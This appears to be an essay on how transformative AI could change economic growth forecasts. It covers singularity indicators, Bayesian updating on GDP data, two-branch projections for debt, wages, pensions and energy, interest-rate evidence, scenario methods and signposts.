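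Effective capital counts better computers as more capital. For Nordhaus, the key question is how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent and growth keeps rising, as it does when improving machines can do every task. If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share shrinks and growth slows towards the growth rate of labour.

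| What should happen before a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | Ambiguous | Left out (hard to measure) |
| Productivity growth rises | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No | Left out (could go either way) |
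| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | Yes, but over a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity grows in ways the statistics miss | No | Left out (hard to measure) |

Nordhaus got the dates in the table by extending the trends until capital's share reached about 80 percent, the level at which growth in his simulation passes 20 percent a year. Five of the seven tests were negative or ambiguous and the other two implied a distant date, so he concluded that the singularity was not near.

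Brynjolfsson, Trammell and Connacher Murphy keep three of these tests up to date in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* and add others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. They dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move in either direction. It might rise if companies build up computers before they get much output from them, but in a fully automated economy it would eventually fall as each machine produced more.

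Of their twelve indicators, two give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. They see "no decisive evidence". The neutral indicators include growth in output, TFP and output per hour, as well as capital's share of the cost of electronics, counted across the whole supply chain. That share would reach 100 percent if machines could make more machines without people, but it is flat or falling slightly.

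Six of the twelve indicators are positive, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. The three researchers estimate how each indicator would have varied if its trend had been flat since 2010. They count a reading in the top 20 percent of that range as mild evidence and one in the top 5 percent as strong. By chance alone, two or three of the twelve should score at least mild. A trend that was already rising before 2019 can also score high just by continuing. Both of the strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing old upward trends. Several of the others overlap because they measure different parts of the growth in computing.

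Real interest rates are more interesting because they can rise before growth does. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab classed real interest rates as neutral in an earlier edition and now classes them as mild evidence. However, heavy government borrowing can also raise them.

### What can quiet data prove?

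Many people take the ordinary GDP figures as evidence that AI won't transform the economy. How much they should count depends on what each side expected to see by now. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the data if A is true ÷ chance of the data if B is true)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose A is a future of explosive growth and B is one of modest growth. Someone who gives A a 20 percent chance has odds of 1 to 4. If quiet data up to 2026, such as flat productivity, had a 90 percent chance under A and a 95 percent chance under B, the ratio is 0.95, and their estimate falls only to 19 percent.

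A more realistic version uses the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, which Korinek and colleagues say diverge almost entirely after 2027. The table shows growth in each scenario. It also compares each faster scenario with the modest one alone, showing what a 20 percent probability of the faster scenario should become if actual growth matches the modest one. As in the earlier discussion of structural breaks, annual growth typically differs from its average by about 2 percentage points.

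| Period | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | 20% belief in substantial becomes | 20% belief in extreme becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to autumn 2026 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 20% | 18% |
| 2027 | 2.2% | 3.3% | about 6% | 18% | 4% |
| 2029 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 8% | practically 0% |

The growth rates for 2029 are the model's published results. The rates for the two earlier periods are rough calculations from its published inputs, so they could be off by a few tenths of a percentage point, or more for the extreme scenario in 2027.

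The first row roughly describes where we are now. Business output outside farming grew by 2.3 percent in the year to the third quarter, before the GDP revision. This is very weak evidence for or against any of the three scenarios, and Korinek and colleagues say none can be ruled out. The extreme scenario would begin to be distinguishable in the data during 2027, somewhat earlier than their summary suggests. But even if growth showed no visible speed-up in 2029, that would not entirely rule out the substantial scenario, because a single bad year can hide three percentage points of extra growth.

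The lack of a boom in the data is strong evidence against forecasts of one by late 2026. If a forecaster had expected 10 percent growth in 2026, the likelihood ratio would be about 1 to 2,000 against her forecast. She can't rescue it by saying the boom is still a few years away, unless she had good reasons for the later date before she saw the data.

Weak evidence can also add up. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.9, would cut the odds by about two-thirds. But GDP, productivity and hours worked in the same year are largely the same observation, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence.

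The scenarios differ sooner in how much people use AI. By the start of 2028, the share of work done with AI would reach 2.2 percent in the modest scenario, 3.9 percent in the substantial one and 7.4 percent in the extreme one. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's capabilities, its use and the resulting productivity gains are growing. To tell the scenarios apart that early, statisticians would need to measure the share of work done with AI, not just count the firms that use it.

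## How would a possible paradigm shift change the futures we call probable?

People who plan for the 2030s usually start from one probable future, in which growth continues at about its present rate, and put a margin of error around it. If they think a paradigm shift might raise growth to a much higher rate, they need two probable futures and an estimate of how likely each one is. They also need a second version of every forecast that assumed steady growth, including those for public debt, wages, pensions, energy and interest rates.

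### One forecast becomes two

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is an 80 percent chance that output grows by 2 percent a year for the next ten years, and a 20 percent chance that it grows by 15 percent a year. After ten years, output would be either 1.22 or 4.05 times today's.

Forecasters often summarise a spread like this with a single number. The median is 1.22, which leaves out the fast branch completely, just as the survey medians of about 2.5 percent growth can. The mean is 0.8 × 1.22 + 0.2 × 4.05, or 1.78, which matches neither branch. Even with the usual yearly variation in growth, output would nearly always end up between 1.1 and 1.4 in the slow branch and between 3.6 and 4.5 in the fast one.

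Suppose a government has to decide how much cargo its ports should be able to handle, and trade rises in line with output. If it builds for the median, the ports will have less than a third of the capacity they need in the fast branch. If it builds for the mean, they will have 46 percent more capacity than they need in the slow branch and less than half of what they need in the fast one. The government would probably do better to build for slow growth and buy the land for a second harbour, so it can expand quickly if growth speeds up.

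The table shows what happens when the chance of the fast branch changes.

| Chance of the fast branch | Median output after ten years | Mean output after ten years | Steady growth that would give the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.22 | 1.22 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.22 | 1.36 | 3.1% |
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.78 | 6.0% |
| 40% | 1.22 | 2.35 | 8.9% |
| 60% | 4.05 | 2.91 | 11.3% |

The mean forecast rises by about 0.28 for every ten percentage points added to the chance of a paradigm shift. The median stays at 1.22 until that chance passes 50 percent, then jumps to 4.05. Two forecasters who put the chance at 49 and 51 percent would therefore give very different medians, even though they agree about almost everything.

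The mean has its own weakness: over longer periods, it depends increasingly on the part of the forecast we know least about. After thirty years, even a 5 percent chance of the fast branch raises mean output from 1.8 to 5.0 times today's. Most of that figure comes from the assumption that an economy can grow by 15 percent a year for three decades.

Two branches are also too few for a real forecast. A third branch with growth of about 6 percent a year would put output close to 1.78, and a catastrophe could put it below today's level. Publishing several branches with their probabilities is still more useful than publishing their average.

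### Forecasts that go wrong together

Suppose a finance ministry relies on five forecasts, each with a 20 percent chance of being badly wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all five are wrong would be about 1 in 3,000. But if the forecasts all fail together when growth leaves its old path, and only then, that chance is 20 percent. A ministry that assumed independent errors would set aside far too little money for the case where all five fail.

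The next table shows the same four forecasts in both branches, using deliberately simple assumptions. A range in the fast branch means that the result depends on something besides growth.

| Forecast after ten years | 2 percent branch | 15 percent branch | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public debt, now 101% of GDP | 101% | 41% to 101% | Taxes cover all spending except interest; real interest rates are 2% in the slow branch and 5% to 15% in the fast one |
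| Total pay of all workers, now 1 | 1.22 | 1.22 to 4.05 | Labour's share of income stays at 60% in the slow branch and ends between 18% and 60% in the fast one |
| Pension of someone who has just retired, now 40% of the average wage | 33% | 10% to 33% | The pension rises only with prices; the number of workers stays the same |
| Energy use, now 1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | Energy used per unit of output falls by 2% a year |

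**Public debt.** *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines a much smaller change in growth in much more detail. It starts from Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projections, in which American federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to TFP growth in business, GDP in 2056 is 16 percent higher than projected and debt is 136 percent of GDP, so the debt ratio rises about half as much as the CBO projects.

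Higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of the 39 percentage points of that improvement. Another 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, after allowing for higher interest rates. The other 30 come from public spending growing more slowly than GDP, partly because the government raises the benefits of people who have already retired in line with prices, not wages. Under the CBO's methods, many other programmes also shrink relative to the economy. Politicians may not let that happen, since they have kept revenue and most kinds of spending outside pensions and health care roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. Dynan and colleagues therefore warn that the improvement may be partly illusory.

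The effect on debt also depends on who receives the extra income. In the most extreme scenario, TFP grows a full percentage point faster and GDP is 35 percent higher after thirty years, but all the gains go to rich owners of capital. Debt falls by 49 percentage points. It would fall by 94 points if the same people received part of the money as pay, because the government taxes pay more heavily than income from capital.

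Even this scenario is far from the 15 percent branch, and we can't simply scale up its results. In the table, debt falls to 41 percent of GDP if the government can borrow at a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of 5 percent, but it doesn't fall if the rate rises to 15 percent along with growth.

**Wages.** *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Korinek and Suh in which wages can rise, stagnate or collapse during the transition to AI that matches people at every task. Workers as a group would earn less in the fast branch than in the slow one only if labour's share of income fell from 60 percent to below about 18 percent.

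But the total doesn't show what happens to individuals. In one of Dynan and colleagues' milder scenarios, GDP grows only slightly faster than now, yet about 3 million Americans are out of work at any given time because of AI. By comparison, Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, and many of the workers who lost them never found similar work.

**Pensions.** In the fast branch, the size of people's pensions would depend heavily on when they retired. The American government bases a new pension on past wages, then raises it only with prices. If wages kept up with output, someone who retired just before growth took off would see their pension fall from 40 to 10 percent of the average wage in ten years, although it would buy as much as before. Someone who retired at the end of those ten years would start with a much larger pension. If capital received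 most of the gains, pensions would keep up with wages, but revenue from the payroll taxes that fund them would grow more slowly than GDP.

Energy demand barely changes in the slow branch and more than triples in the fast one. Power stations take years to build, so power companies have to choose between these forecasts well in advance. If they all prepare for slow growth, a shortage of electricity could delay the fast branch.

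### What do interest rates say about the fast branch?

Interest rates are unusual among these forecasts because investors set them every day with their own money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real rates should therefore rise well before AI transforms the economy. As with Stanford's interest-rate indicator, the reasoning is that people who expect to be much richer save less. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save, so the prospect of either explosive growth or extinction should raise interest rates, though the two might move share prices in opposite directions.

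Economists often describe the link with the Ramsey rule, to which one can add a term for extinction:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is expected growth, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *γ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent, *γ* is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, then expected growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 15 percent gives about 16 percent.

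Chow and his co-authors show that high long-term real interest rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth. They found a similar link using professional forecasts of inflation for 89 countries. They acknowledge that the charts for the four countries cover only a few decades, with overlapping periods. Rich countries have also never expected growth of 15 percent.

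The 30-year real interest rate was 2.75 percent in March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range, according to Halperin in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He thinks this shows that investors don't confidently expect 30 percent growth any time soon, though he says an expectation of 5 percent growth would be hard to detect this way. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low rates that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets are badly wrong about it.

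Third, investors may think the fast branch is possible but unlikely. Using the same numbers as before, a 20 percent chance of 15 percent growth would raise the 30-year real rate only from 3.0 to 3.8 percent, while an 80 percent chance would raise it to 8.3 percent. A small chance has little effect because lenders value a repayment most in the branch where they are poorer, so the slow branch largely determines what they will pay for a bond. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that fast growth is not nearly certain, but weak evidence against a one-in-five chance of it.

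Some economists doubt that interest rates would rise even if investors expected fast growth. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that growth also brings new and better goods. If a dollar will buy something far more valuable in ten years, people may want to save more now. For example, someone who expects treatments that slow ageing might save for them.

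The economist Caleb Maresca raises an objection based on inequality. In his model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. This can happen if AI enriches shareholders but people who buy safe bonds expect to have less and so save more.

Faster growth could also make government bonds safer. Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026) report in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that when slower growth reduces American government revenue by a dollar, spending falls by only about eight cents. When growth speeds up, most of the extra revenue can therefore go towards the debt. They calculate that half a percentage point of extra growth would hold debt near 124 percent of GDP in 2055 instead of 172 percent, a somewhat larger improvement than Dynan and colleagues found.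 Investors who expect this improvement should accept a lower interest rate.

Bond markets' reaction to AI news fits these objections better than it fits the original argument. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

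In the simplest model, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Maresca's argument and the fiscal one can both explain lower yields without slower growth, and Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which explanation is right. Their sample of thirty events is also small, and leaving out certain pairs of releases can make the result statistically insignificant. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to an earlier version of their paper, found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of models that anyone could download. None of these theories obviously predicts that difference.

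Interest rates are therefore poor evidence about the fast branch until economists agree on whether it would raise or lower them. Lenzu (2026) notes that AI may change potential output and the natural rate of interest, which central banks use as benchmarks. A central bank that kept the slow branch's benchmarks in the fast branch could set interest rates at the wrong level for years.

### Equal attention or probabilities?

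Dator would reject the 80 and 20 percent. He tells people to consider all four of his images of the future "in equal measure and sincerity", and says no scenario is the most likely. In his workshops, a group has to accept one future for a while, as if already living in it. The members then list five things to do now to bring about the parts they like and five to prevent the parts they don't.

This works well as a rule for dividing attention. Dator has found that most people begin by assuming the future will be a continuation of the present, and a group can easily put off discussing a branch with a 20 percent probability. A group that has to spend a whole session on the fast-growth branch may notice that its pension rules don't work there. It can then fix them without agreeing on how likely fast growth is.

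Equal likelihood is hard to defend as a claim about probability. With four images, each gets 25 percent. If someone split transformation into a good and a bad version, each of the five images would get 20 percent, and the total chance of transformation would rise to 40 percent, although nobody had learned anything new about the world. Dator himself also asks each group, in his worksheet, how probable its future is.

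Probabilities are more useful when preparation costs money. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of losses in the fast branch. It pays for itself on average if the chance of that branch is above 10 percent. The people deciding don't have to agree on an exact figure, since anyone whose estimate is between 15 and 60 percent would buy it. A government that refuses to name a probability still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard, so it acts as if the chance were above or below 10 percent. People can also score a forecaster who gives many probabilities against later events, which they can't do with a set of scenarios that has none.

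Decisions depend on how good or bad each future would be, as well as how probable it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs faster growth from AI against the risk that AI wipes out humanity. Its results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk, so two governments that agreed on every probability could still choose opposite policies.

Many scenarios about AI leave out probabilities. Dynan and colleagues thought it would be "exceedingly difficult" to assign probabilities to their four scenarios, and instead looked for policies that would work reasonably well in all four. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, considered adding likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each scenario seriously.

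CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI quickly automates AI research and whether one developer or many control the most advanced AI. CFG built them from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI makes AI research at least three times as fast. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest.

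The team chose scenarios partly for their relevance, so we can't infer the chance of a bad ending from the number of scenarios that end badly. For instance, the team left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did this because misuse matters more for policy, not because harmless use is unlikely.

CFG also claims that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", since even today's AI could change work and culture if enough people used it. That may be true of society, but it doesn't follow that growth would change. In one ending of Plateau, investors lose faith in AI in 2027, and by 2029 people regard it as just another tool. That economy could easily keep growing by 2 percent a year. Anyone using CFG's scenarios to think about growth would have to add their own growth rates, and should count this ending as part of the slow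 branch.

### Signposts

A signpost is an observation that would make one branch more likely and the other less. It helps only if people decide in advance what would count, because they can read almost any news about AI as support for what they already believe. The thresholds below are rough judgements, except for the threefold speed-up in AI research, which CFG uses, and AI doing about 7 percent of work by the start of 2028, which is from the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

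| Observation | Branch it favours | When it could be visible |
|---|---|---|
| Companies cut spending on data centres, and new AI models stop improving on tests | Slow | 2027 |
| AI makes AI research at least three times as fast | Fast | 2027, if companies publish measurements |
| AI does 7 percent or more of all work | Fast | Early 2028 |
| Output per hour grows by over 4 percent a year in industries that use AI but don't make it | Fast | 2028 or 2029 |
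| Factories build useful general-purpose robots, and production doubles every year | Fast | Around 2030 |
| AI can do most office work, but productivity growth hasn't changed | Slow | Around 2030 |
| GDP grows by more than 5 percent a year for two years | Fast | 2029 or later |

The earliest signposts are also the least conclusive. AI research could speed up threefold without much effect on the rest of the economy, because weak links and slow experiments could still hold back growth. Productivity in ordinary industries is much more direct evidence of a wider speedup, but it takes longer to measure.

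Some popular indicators would do little to show which branch we are in. CFG suggests a billion weekly users as a threshold for rapid uptake, but people could use AI that much in either branch. Another threshold it suggests is a rise of 5 percentage points in American unemployment caused by AI. That would be a disaster for many workers, but it could happen in the slow branch if firms replaced people without producing much more.

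We already have one reading of the first signpost. In Plateau, money for large data centres becomes scarce and progress in AI slows by late 2026. Spending on data centres has instead risen sharply, and AI models have kept improving. So that version of the slow branch hasn't happened on schedule, though investors could still lose faith later, and the economy could grow slowly even if AI keeps getting better.

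By Bayes' rule, an observation that is three times as likely in the fast branch as in the slow one raises the chance of the fast branch from 20 to 43 percent. In the ten-year example, mean output rises from 1.78 to 2.43 times today's, while the median stays at 1.22. A second, independent observation of the same strength raises the chance to 69 percent and the median to 4.05. The forecasts for debt, pay, pensions and energy would have to change at the same time.

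Planners who waited for GDP to confirm the fast branch would act too late. After one year of 15 percent growth, output would already be about 13 percent higher than in the slow branch. A power station approved then might not open until output had doubled.
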